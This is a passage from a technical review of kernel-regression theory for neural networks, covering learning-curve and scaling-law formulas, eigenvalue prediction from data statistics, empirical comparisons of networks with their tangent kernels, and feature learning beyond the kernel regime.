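Cheng and Montanari proved the formula in 2022, with relative errors that shrink as 1/√n for the target's part and as 1/n for the noise. But their assumptions about the features exclude most nonlinear kernels on a sphere, and they require the target to be considerably smoother than a finite norm requires. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, removed both restrictions. Their theorem allows any target with a finite mean square and gives explicit error bounds at finite n. It assumes that the strong modes don't take extreme values too often and that the weak modes' part of the kernel matrix is close to a fixed diagonal matrix. They verified these conditions for kernels that depend only on the angle between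 inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere.

Nobody has verified the conditions for real images, so the evidence there is experimental. Misiakiewicz and Saeed fitted MNIST digits without a ridge, using two Gaussian kernels and the NTK of a five-layer ReLU network. The formula closely matched the average test error for training sets of 2 to 20,000 images. To apply the formula, they estimated the eigenvalues and the target's components from 25,000 labelled images, more than they used in any of the fits. Such a test confirms that the formula describes learning correctly, but someone with only the training set could not predict the test error this way.

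A related formula does help in that case. In the theory, the average training error is (δ/(nκ))² times the test error, and by the equation for κ, δ/(nκ) equals 1 minus the total learnability divided by n. The total learnability is the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, which we can compute. So

test error ≈ (training error)/(1 − trace/n)².

If the trace is half of n, for example, the test error is about four times the training error. Statisticians call this estimate generalised cross-validation, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that, under their conditions, it is accurate for a range of ridge parameters down to zero. In *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues (2020) derived a similar estimate that uses only the training data. It was very accurate for several standard kernels on MNIST and Higgs, a particle-physics dataset.

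### Training time and sample size

Modes with large eigenvalues are learned first both during training and as the training set grows, but for different reasons. During training on a fixed dataset, the flow fits mode i at a rate of roughly nλ_i, regardless of the other eigenvalues. As the training set grows, how well a mode is learned also depends on the other eigenvalues, because raising one eigenvalue increases that mode's learnability and lowers that of the others.

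Longer training also can't replace more data. In the worked example with n = 100, gradient flow eventually fits the weak target's labels exactly, but the learnability of the weak modes never rises above 0.09. Raising it to 0.49 takes 500 examples. Each new example increases L_i in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i), so it mostly benefits modes that are already partly learned.

For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues found that kernel regression learns in stages as the amount of data grows. The modes are polynomials grouped by degree, and the roughly d^k/k! modes of degree k all have the same eigenvalue. When n is of order d², regression has learned the constant and linear modes, part of the quadratic ones, and almost nothing of higher degree. A similar experiment used a Gaussian kernel on normally distributed inputs in 20 dimensions, which have 20 linear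 modes and 210 quadratic ones. With a small ridge, the test error dropped sharply near n = 20 and again near n = 210.

The two orders together explain an observation about neural networks that Nakkiran and co-workers called the deep bootstrap. They found that a network's test error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of the training set until the network has nearly fitted that set. Simon and colleagues modelled this with ridge regression, using n/δ as the training time for a loss averaged over examples, where extra data does not speed up training. Early in training, κ is close to δ/n, so it depends on n only through the training time. Late in training, κ settles at its ridgeless value, which only more data can lower. In the worked example, κ is 0.12 for n = 100 and δ = 10. Using ten times as much data with the same training time lowers κ only to 0.10.

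The resulting curves for kernel regression on MNIST looked much like those of an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10. This similarity in shape across different tasks shows that kernel regression reproduces the phenomenon, but not that the image network works the same way.

Kramp and colleagues directly derived the test error as a function of time for gradient flow with random noise in its updates. The error falls to a minimum and then rises, as expected from Yao and colleagues' analysis of early stopping.

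### Scaling laws

The test error of many networks falls as a power of the number of examples, a pattern called a scaling law. Kernel regression does the same when its eigenvalues and the target's components follow power laws, and the formula gives the exponent. Suppose λ_i falls as i^(−b) and v_i² as i^(−a), with no noise and no ridge. Then κ falls as n^(−b), and regression learns roughly the first n modes. The components beyond these add up to about n^(−(a−1)). The small errors that remain in the learned modes add up to about n^(−2b) if a is large. Bordelon and colleagues thus found that the test error falls as

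n^(−min(a − 1, 2b)).

With a fixed ridge penalty, κ falls only as 1/n, so the exponent at which the error falls with n is divided by b. For a = 1.5 and b = 2, halving the error takes 4 times as much data without the ridge and 16 times as much with it.

If a − 1 is below 2b, the ridgeless exponent depends on how fast the target's components decay, not the eigenvalues. The kernel still matters because it determines the modes and their order. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses infinitely wide convolutional networks, whose kernels compare small patches of an image. Learning a general function in high dimensions takes an impractical number of examples, but these networks avoid the problem when the target depends only on small patches.

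The kernel calculation shows that a power law can arise without feature learning, but a scaling law in a real network does not show that the network is in the kernel regime. Feature learning may also change the exponent.

### Predicting the eigenvalues from the data

Applying the error formula to real data normally requires building a large kernel matrix and computing its eigenvectors. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't reveal what the modes are. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found an approximate formula for the eigenvalues and modes of rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. These include the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the NTK of a fully connected network.

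The formula needs the covariance matrix of the inputs, after subtracting their mean. Let γ_1, γ_2, … be the variances along the data's principal directions, and let z_1, z_2, … be an input's coordinates along those directions, each rescaled to have variance 1. On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, the kernel has an expansion

k(x, x') = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!)(x · x')^ℓ.

Each mode is then a product of polynomials, one of degree α_i in each coordinate z_i, and its eigenvalue is

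λ = c_ℓ · γ_1^α_1 · γ_2^α_2 · …, where ℓ = α_1 + α_2 + … is the total degree.

The polynomials are Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal when z is a standard Gaussian variable. The first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. They arise because the constant mode has by far the largest eigenvalue, followed by the linear modes and then the quadratic ones, and each mode must be orthogonal to those before it. For example, subtracting 1 from z² makes it orthogonal to the constant.

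For example, the kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/(2s²)) has c_ℓ proportional to s^(−2ℓ). With s² = 4, γ_1 = 1 and γ_2 = 0.25, the eigenvalues relative to the constant mode are 0.25 for z_1, 0.0625 for z_2, 0.0625 for the quadratic in z_1 and 0.016 for z_1z_2. Kernel regression therefore needs about as much data to learn a quadratic in z_1 as a linear function of z_2.

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, for Gaussian data in two limits. In the first, the width of a Gaussian kernel goes to infinity. In the second, the kernel depends only on x · x' and its coefficients c_ℓ fall off ever faster. For real data, the formula is a conjecture that has to be tested in each case.

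They tested the theory on three image datasets: ImageNet-32, shrunken photographs; SVHN, photographs of house numbers; and CIFAR-5m, over five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The targets included single polynomials and real labels, such as whether an image showed a vehicle or an animal, or whether a digit was even or odd. Predicted test errors closely followed the measured ones as the training set grew. For polynomials on ImageNet-32, the theory also predicted how many examples were needed to reach an error of 0.5, including the constant factors that scaling laws leave out.

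The predictions also require the target's components, and while the covariance gives the eigenvalues, finding these components took 80,000 labelled examples. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials are not quite orthogonal, and projecting the labels onto each polynomial separately counts some of the signal twice. Making the polynomials orthogonal on the sample first corrected this, and the same decomposition was then used for every kernel.

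The formula fails in three situations:

- The kernel is too narrow for the data. Higher-degree modes then have eigenvalues as large as those of lower degree, and the order breaks down.
- The data have too few effective dimensions, defined as (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i². Inputs then vary a lot in length, while the formula uses the kernel's values on a single sphere. About 20 effective dimensions were enough for the Laplacian kernel. The Gaussian kernel worked even with few dimensions because it is smooth where x = x'.
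- The data are too far from Gaussian. Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. More complex images worked better because their main coordinates looked more Gaussian.

For the Laplacian kernel and the ReLU NTK, the coefficients c_ℓ eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues increase with degree. Karkada and colleagues therefore cut the series off, usually between degrees 5 and 10. For these kernels, they also rescaled the images to equal length and made their variances more even. The predictions for real labels were worse without the rescaling. The theory's success on images therefore depends partly on suitable kernels and preprocessing, but with those choices it predicts test error from statistics of the data.

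The last experiment trained networks outside the kernel regime. Each had two hidden layers of 8,192 ReLU units, used a parametrisation that lets the hidden layers learn features, and learned a single Hermite polynomial from a stream of fresh examples. On both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, the eigenvalue λ from the formula predicted which polynomials took longest to learn. But training time grew as 1/√λ, rather than 1/λ as in the kernel regime, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn instead of 100 times. Since each network learned only one polynomial, the experiment does not test whether features learned for one part of a target speed up the learning of another.

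## How closely real networks follow their kernels

The theorem on wide networks guarantees a match with kernel regression in the limit, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular network is close to that limit. Researchers have compared networks with their kernels in four ways:

1. They follow the network's outputs during training and compare them with the outputs of its linearisation.
2. They compare final predictions on individual test inputs.
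3. They compare accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly.
4. They compare how fast the test error falls as the training set grows.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. Accuracy is the easiest to measure, but two models with equal accuracy can compute different functions. Suppose a network and a kernel each correctly classify 80% of the test images in a ten-class task. They could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 40%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 36%. In Mingard's comparison on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the two methods had similar accuracies but differed sharply on some images.

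Most of the experiments on training from scratch date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show which conditions make the kernel model fail.

### Training paths

In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using 256 training images, squared loss and a learning rate of 0.01. They calculated the training path of the linearised network from the tangent kernel at initialisation. This path closely matched the real one, both for outputs on individual images and for individual weights. The infinite-width kernel predicted the real path less accurately, because at this width the random starting weights shift the kernel more than training does.

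They then trained a wide residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Every layer had 1,024 channels, which is the measure of width in a convolutional network. They trained it with squared loss, momentum and batches of eight images. The network and its linearisation again had similar outputs and accuracies during training. Lee and colleagues concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may be in the kernel regime.

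The experiments show only that finite networks can reach the kernel regime on real data. They don't show that ordinary training usually stays there, because the learning rates were small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation and the residual network had been modified to have the same large width throughout.

### Predictions and accuracy

*Neural Tangents* (2019), the paper that introduced the software library of the same name, compares an exact infinite-width prediction with an ensemble of 100 trained networks whose hidden layers have 2,048 units. The two agree very well. Averaging over the ensemble removes most of the effect of each network's random initialisation, so a fair test of a single network has to include its initial function in the formula.

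Larger tests have mostly compared accuracy. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of a convolutional network and applied it to all of CIFAR-10. They compared the kernel with networks of 1,024 channels, trained with squared loss and without data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the output layer.

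| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about ten points above the previous best for a fixed kernel of this kind. Pooling helped both the networks and their kernels, which suggests that part of a network's success comes from its architecture and carries over to the kernel. But without pooling, depth helped the networks far more than their kernels, and with pooling, networks of four or more layers were 5 to 7 points more accurate than their kernels.

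Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to finite width. The learning rate may also have contributed, since they tried three rates for each network and reported the most accurate result, whether or not the network stayed near its linearisation.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, separated some of these causes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate and no regularisation, and compared them with their linearisations and with the infinite-width NTK. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. Each ensemble averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts. These are the test accuracies under the NTK parametrisation:

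| Architecture | One network | Network ensemble | One linearised network | Linearised ensemble | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 71% | 56% | 65% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81% | 85% | about 70% | not available | 77% |

For the fully connected architecture, a single network was 12 points less accurate than the kernel, but averaging over random starts removed the gap. Subtracting the starting function from a single network raised its accuracy from 46% to 52%. Most of the difference therefore comes from the random start.

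It doesn't explain the convolutional results. Without pooling, the linearised ensemble came within two points of the kernel, while the ensemble of real networks did better than both. The real networks had therefore learned something that their linearisations had not. With pooling, even one ordinary network beat the kernel. (The low figure for the pooled linearised network reflects slow training. Its slowest modes were so slow that it had not fitted 90% of the training images after more than ten million steps.)

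Standard training methods widened the difference further. Weight decay combined with early stopping raised the accuracy of the unpooled convolutional network from 61% to 76%, well above its kernel's accuracy. Large learning rates also helped in most cases. Both changes move even a wide network away from the kernel solution.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to which kernel describes training. The NTK describes training, but Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP kernel usually predicted slightly better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST when they tuned the ridge penalty separately for each kernel. The NNGP kernel is therefore a good choice for making accurate predictions.

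Changing the test inputs can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary test accuracy. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image. In the infinite-width limit, this sharing makes no difference to the output unless the network also pools, although one might expect it to help with shifted images. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, the wide unpooled network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a network with 128 channels and weight decay lost it much more slowly.

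### Error as the training set grows

A kernel and a network can have the same accuracy on one training set and still benefit differently from more data. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares how fast their errors fall as the training set grows. They trained a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. For a fair comparison, they used squared loss, the NTK parametrisation and the same optimiser settings for the network and its kernels, with a learning rate low enough for the linearisation to converge.

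In each case, the test error fell roughly as n^(−b). A larger b means that the method gains more from extra data:

| Method | b | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network kept its advantage under every change tested. Its exponent was 0.276 with a width of 16 and 0.279 with a width of 1,024. It was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower. Full-batch training, training without momentum and training to convergence gave values between 0.29 and 0.31, so small batches and early stopping do not explain its advantage.

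A wide enough network should lose this advantage, because the network and its kernels must agree at infinite width. Vyas and colleagues found that, with 4,000 training images, widening the network first reduced its test error and then increased it towards the kernel's. The increase was clearer in a second experiment, in which they trained networks with widths of up to 4,096 to tell odd digits from even ones in 1,000 photographs of house numbers.

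This seems to conflict with the 2019 result that a wide residual network with 1,024 channels stayed close to its linearisation. But the architectures and learning rates differed, and two methods with similar training curves on one dataset may still improve at different rates with more data.

The learning rate can also change which architecture does better. In one task from *Is deeper better?* (2020), the NTK of a network with seven hidden layers classified the data correctly, while the NTK for one hidden layer failed. Trained networks matched this ranking when the learning rate was very small. At each network's best learning rate, however, the shallow network did better, so the kernels' ranking was wrong for ordinary training.

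These scaling experiments used two-class tasks partly because kernel methods take so much computation on large datasets. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) addressed this problem, and notes that researchers had measured the scaling laws of neural networks over many orders of magnitude, but not those of the corresponding kernels. Most earlier comparisons therefore covered only a small part of the range of dataset sizes relevant to practical networks.

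### How the kernel changes during training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured when a network that outperforms its initial kernel diverges from it during training. They used ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the full network for varying numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), replaced it with its linearisation at that point, and continued training the linearisation. This gives the performance of the tangent kernel at each stage.

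Linearising the network after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the test error from linearising at initialisation. A network linearised after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as one trained normally for all 200. The kernel changed fastest during the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slower, steady rate.

To check whether the learning rate was responsible, Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network with a very low learning rate and compared it with the linearised one. In the first few epochs the full network still did substantially better, so small steps alone did not put it in the kernel regime. This difference later disappeared. A tangent kernel can therefore model later training well even when the initial kernel is a poor model of training as a whole.

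Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea that the kernel improves quickly and then enters a slower phase. In their experiment, the kernel's test error hardly changed for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, and then fell in a straight line on a log-log plot of error against time. They saw no slowdown before the network had fitted more than 95% of its training examples.

They consider this compatible with the earlier measurements. An error that falls as t^(−0.3) drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 but by only 1% between epochs 30 and 31. On a linear time axis this looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one, although the same power law holds throughout. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether there are two distinct phases. Both groups found that the initial kernel stopped describing the network early in training.

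### Regression with the trained kernel

Regression with the tangent kernel from the end of training matches the network's test error much more closely than regression with the initial kernel. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n examples, extracted its empirical NTK and used that kernel for regression on the same n examples. The regression's test error was very close to the network's, and it stayed close when they used n fresh examples instead. In this sense, the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage over its initial kernel.

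But one trained kernel does not account for the network's scaling law. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels after training on 16,000 and 64,000 examples and fitted each to training sets of different sizes. The kernels had scaling exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network. The kernel also improved as the network saw more data. Among kernels from networks trained on up to about a million examples, those from larger training sets gave lower test errors when each was fitted to only 500 examples. More data therefore helps the network both by improving its kernel and by giving that kernel more examples to fit.

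Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) made a similar comparison in materials science in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*. They trained a network to predict the temperature below which a compound becomes superconducting, using only the proportions of the compound's chemical elements. They then ran kernel ridge regression with the network's tangent kernel from before training and with the one from after.

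| Method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Regression with initial kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel nearly reproduces the network's error. It also groups materials in ways that their compositions do not suggest. For example, CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ share no elements but are close together under the trained kernel. Both are heavy-fermion materials, a family for which the training data contained no labels.

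The initial kernel's failure looks exaggerated, however. The average temperature in the comparison is 17.5 K, so always predicting 0 K would give a mean absolute error of about 17.5 K, which is lower than the initial kernel's. Kernel ridge regression can get close to that error with a very large ridge parameter. The initial kernel may well be much worse than the trained one, but part of the tenfold difference probably comes from a poorly chosen ridge parameter or a numerical problem.

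*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained kernel to bound the gap between training and test error. The bound depends on an effective dimension, computed from the gradients and the curvature of the loss at the trained parameters. For a model linear in its parameters, the effective dimension is Σ_i (μ_i/(μ_i + λ))², where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the noise level is fixed and the average training loss is bounded, the gap is at most of order √(D/n), where D is the average effective dimension.

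The bound doesn't require the network to stay near its starting point, so it can apply to networks that learn features. But Kharel and colleagues measure test error with new noisy labels at the same inputs, so the bound does not cover predictions at new inputs. Like the path kernel, the bound is available only after training.

The initial kernel can still rank tasks correctly by difficulty, even if it predicts the wrong error for each of them. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) finds that the alignment between a task's labels and the empirical NTK at initialisation is a good guide to how hard the task is for a network, relative to other tasks.

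### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on a new task, is the most favourable case for the kernel model because the tangent kernel has already adapted to related data and the model may need only a small change. By the criterion in the section on the tangent kernel, a smaller initial error makes a model closer to linear over the distance its parameters have to move.

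In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested how closely fine-tuning follows its kernel. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. Prompt-based fine-tuning turns each task into a missing-word problem. To classify a film review, for instance, one adds "It was ___" and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Standard fine-tuning instead attaches a new output layer.

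"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" proves that prompt-based fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime as the model's width grows, provided that wider pretrained models come closer to solving the task before fine-tuning. A model with a new, randomly initialised output layer cannot meet this condition, because its initial error stays large at any width.

In the experiments, regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel did about as well as prompt-based fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. These are some of the results for 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent:

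| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| SNLI (whether a sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral to another) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The prompt strongly affected how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. On tasks where the kernel was within 3 points of prompt-based fine-tuning, the gap under standard fine-tuning was as large as 16 points. Malladi and colleagues also attribute the kernel's failures to unsuitable prompts. The prompt for TREC, for example, was only a colon, which gives the model little indication of what to predict.

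Besides comparing accuracy, Malladi and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model stayed close to its linearisation and whether its kernel stayed roughly fixed. Of the 12 tasks, 8 met both conditions consistently. The thresholds were generous. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be below 2.0, which would allow an entry to nearly triple. They say they chose these values by hand and ask readers to look at the underlying numbers. The results show that the kernel model is often a useful approximation for these tasks, but they don't establish that fine-tuning and kernel regression learn the same function.

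The optimiser needs its own kernel. Language models usually train with Adam, which early in training moves each parameter by about the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The change at x caused by an example x' is then proportional to

∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x'; θ₀)).

This function is not symmetric in x and x', so it isn't strictly a kernel, although one can still use it for a form of regression. It applies only early in training. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when the batches are large.

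The kernel view also offers an explanation of why LoRA works, which fine-tunes a large model by training a low-rank addition to each weight matrix. At the start of training, the gradients of the trainable part are a random projection of the full gradients. Random projections to enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products, so LoRA's tangent kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning. LoRA should therefore learn nearly the same function as full fine-tuning with far fewer trainable parameters, though this argument applies only if full fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime.

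All these experiments used one model and small classification tasks. The theory also covers models that predict the next word, but fine-tuning a current model on a large dataset may require changing it much more than learning from 64 examples per class does. Whether the kernel model applies depends on the network, the prompt, the amount of data and the learning rate, so it has to be measured in each case.

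### What to check before using the kernel model

The most direct check is how far the tangent kernel moves. Fort and colleagues compare the kernel matrices K and K' from two points in training by

1 − tr(KK')/(‖K‖·‖K'‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if the matrices are proportional. In the earlier two-point example, K had rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If training turned these into (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the distance would be 0.4, and the network would now learn the contrast between the points faster than the pattern they share. The measure ignores overall size, so it is worth checking tr(K) as well. A kernel that doubled everywhere would have a distance of 0, but the network would learn twice as fast.

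Next, compare predictions on individual test inputs. Fort and colleagues divide the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree by the share expected if their errors were independent. With error rates p and p' and C classes, the expected share is

p(1 − p') + p'(1 − p) + pp'(C − 2)/(C − 1).

Two ten-class classifiers with 20% error would disagree on about 36% of test inputs if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. If they actually disagree on 9%, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 0.25, so they have many errors in common. Two networks trained from different random starts also disagree, and their ratio provides a baseline. If the kernel disagrees with a network much more than a second network does, the random start is unlikely to explain the difference.

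A network follows its kernel closely only if the learning rate is below the threshold at which the linearised network diverges. In their 2020 experiments, Lee and colleagues estimated this threshold from the tangent kernel on 16 random training images. A rate below the threshold does not guarantee a close match, since the networks of Vyas and colleagues trained below it and still outperformed their kernels.

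Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence between a network and its kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while in practice it is usually much smaller. A simple test of whether a network is close to its infinite-width limit is to train it again at two or four times the width. If its predictions, averaged over several random initialisations, change noticeably, the original network was not close.

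The n-by-n kernel matrix is difficult to store and solve for large datasets. For 50,000 examples, it has 2.5 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes in double precision. For a million examples, it takes 8 terabytes, and solving the linear system directly takes 8,000 times as many operations as for 50,000. Computing the entries can also take a long time. For convolutional networks with pooling, each entry requires comparing every position in one image with every position in the other, and Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours for CIFAR-10. These kernels also have such small eigenvalues that single-precision arithmetic failed at around 10,000 examples.

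The empirical kernel of a network with C outputs is even larger, because it has a C-by-C block for each pair of inputs. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the full matrix takes 2 terabytes. Random projections of the gradients reduce the memory needed, and *AdaptNTK* uses them to keep a trained network's kernel manageable. The checks on kernel movement and disagreement take much less computation than the full regression, since a few hundred inputs are often enough to show that a network has left the kernel regime.

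## Learned features, and what a fixed kernel cannot do

A fixed kernel compares inputs in the same way whatever the task, while the kernels of real networks change during training. The theory of wide networks seems to rule out such change only because of how it scales the network's output. With other scalings, even an infinitely wide network can learn features.

### What counts as feature learning

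Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, give an exact definition. Let h_t(x) be the list of activities of the m units in the last hidden layer after t training steps. A way of scaling the network admits feature learning if a typical entry of h_t(x) − h_0(x) stays above some fixed positive size as m goes to infinity. This has to happen for at least one choice of training data, loss, learning rate, input and number of steps. For the networks they study, it is equivalent to a change in the feature kernel,

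F_t(x, x') = h_t(x) · h_t(x')/m,

which determines what a new output layer would learn on top of the frozen hidden layers. The definition only requires the features to move. Whether the movement helps with the task is a separate question.

Under the NTK parametrisation, the features barely change in a wide network. When the output changes by 1, each weight and each hidden unit's activity change by only about 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. With 10,000 hidden units, that is about 0.01. The change in the feature kernel also shrinks to zero as the width grows, because the kernel averages over units, whereas the output adds up their coordinated changes.

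### Keeping features moving at infinite width

For a network with one hidden layer, the remedy is mean-field scaling, which divides the output by m instead of √m and multiplies the learning rate by m. Each unit then has so little influence on the output that, for the output to change by 1, the units have to change by an amount that does not shrink as m grows.

A network with no nonlinearity shows the difference. Let f(x) be the sum of v_j(u_j · x) over the hidden units, divided by √m or m. The inputs have two coordinates, all weights start as standard Gaussian draws, and the output starts at zero. Gradient flow trains the network on one example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. Solving the equations gives these results for m = 10,000:

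| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output is the sum divided by | √m | m |
| Learning rate multiplied by | 1 | m |
| Final output at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature kernel of (1, 0) with itself, before and after | 1 and 1.00005 | 1 and 1.41 |
| Feature kernel of (0, 1) with itself, before and after | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Both networks fit the label, but only the mean-field network's hidden units become more sensitive to the coordinate that the label depends on. A new output layer trained on these units would learn functions of that coordinate 41% faster than functions of the other coordinate. Widening the networks further leaves the mean-field ratio at 1.41 and moves the other network's ratio, 1.00005, even closer to 1.

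Yang and Hu extended this to deep networks with the maximal update parametrisation (μP). It starts the output weights at size 1/m instead of 1/√m, and scales the updates so that every layer changes as much as it can while training stays stable. They also proved that, for any scaling in a broad family that trains stably and changes the function, the infinite-width limit either learns features or is gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard parametrisation has a fixed-kernel limit, because it is stable at large widths only if the learning rate shrinks as 1/m. The proof covers networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. It doesn't rule out feature learning in finite networks under the standard parametrisation.

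In the feature-learning limits, the output starts at zero for every input, and the trained function doesn't depend on the random draw of the initial weights. It therefore lacks the term left over from random initialisation that separates a single wide network from the posterior mean in the NTK limit. For the same reason, the trained network can't be a random draw from a Bayesian posterior.

Computing these limits is much harder than computing the NTK, so Yang and Hu tested them on small networks. One test used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Under the NTK limit, the vectors for US cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated the cities from the states. The feature-learning limit also outperformed finite networks on Word2Vec and on a few-shot image task, and the finite networks approached its performance as they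 grew wider.

*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deep networks under μP can learn features and still reach a global minimum of the training loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. An infinitely wide network is therefore not always equivalent to kernel regression, and a finite network that beats its NTK may be approaching a different infinite-width limit.

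### Finding a hidden direction

Learned features matter most when the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Suppose the input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates and the target is g(z), where z = u · x is the input's coordinate along an unknown direction u. If u were known, this would be a one-dimensional regression problem, but the learner has to find u from the examples.

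The sum rule for learnability implies that a kernel that treats all directions alike can't do this efficiently. Take g(z) = z³ − 3z, a polynomial of degree three with no linear part. There are about d³/6 modes of degree three, covering all directions, and by symmetry they all have the same learnability. Their learnabilities sum to at most n, the number of examples, so each is at most 6n/d³. With d = 1,000 and a million examples, this bound is 0.006, so the test error is at least 98.8% of the error from always predicting zero. In general, such a kernel needs on the order of d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q, as *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) notes.

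A network can instead turn its hidden units towards u. At a random start, a unit's weights overlap with u by only about 1/√d. The degree-k part of the target pulls them towards u with a strength proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1. A linear part therefore pulls strongly from the beginning, but a cubic part pulls with a strength of only about 1/d. The information exponent is the lowest degree k with a nonzero component. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) report in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that when k is at least 2, stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(k−1) examples if it uses each example once. They proved that smoothing the loss first reduces this to d^(k/2).

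Using examples more than once helps further. The second time the network trains on an example, its error already depends on the label through the first update, so the new update depends nonlinearly on the label. This can make it possible to learn a direction that the network couldn't find from the labels alone. For example, z³ − 3z has no linear part, but its cube does. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), reusing batches reduces the number of examples needed to roughly d for any polynomial target.

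For the cubic target with d = 1,000, the results compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Growth with d | Order of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that treats all directions alike | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used once | d² | 1,000,000 |
| The same with a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 30,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent with reused batches | d | 1,000 |

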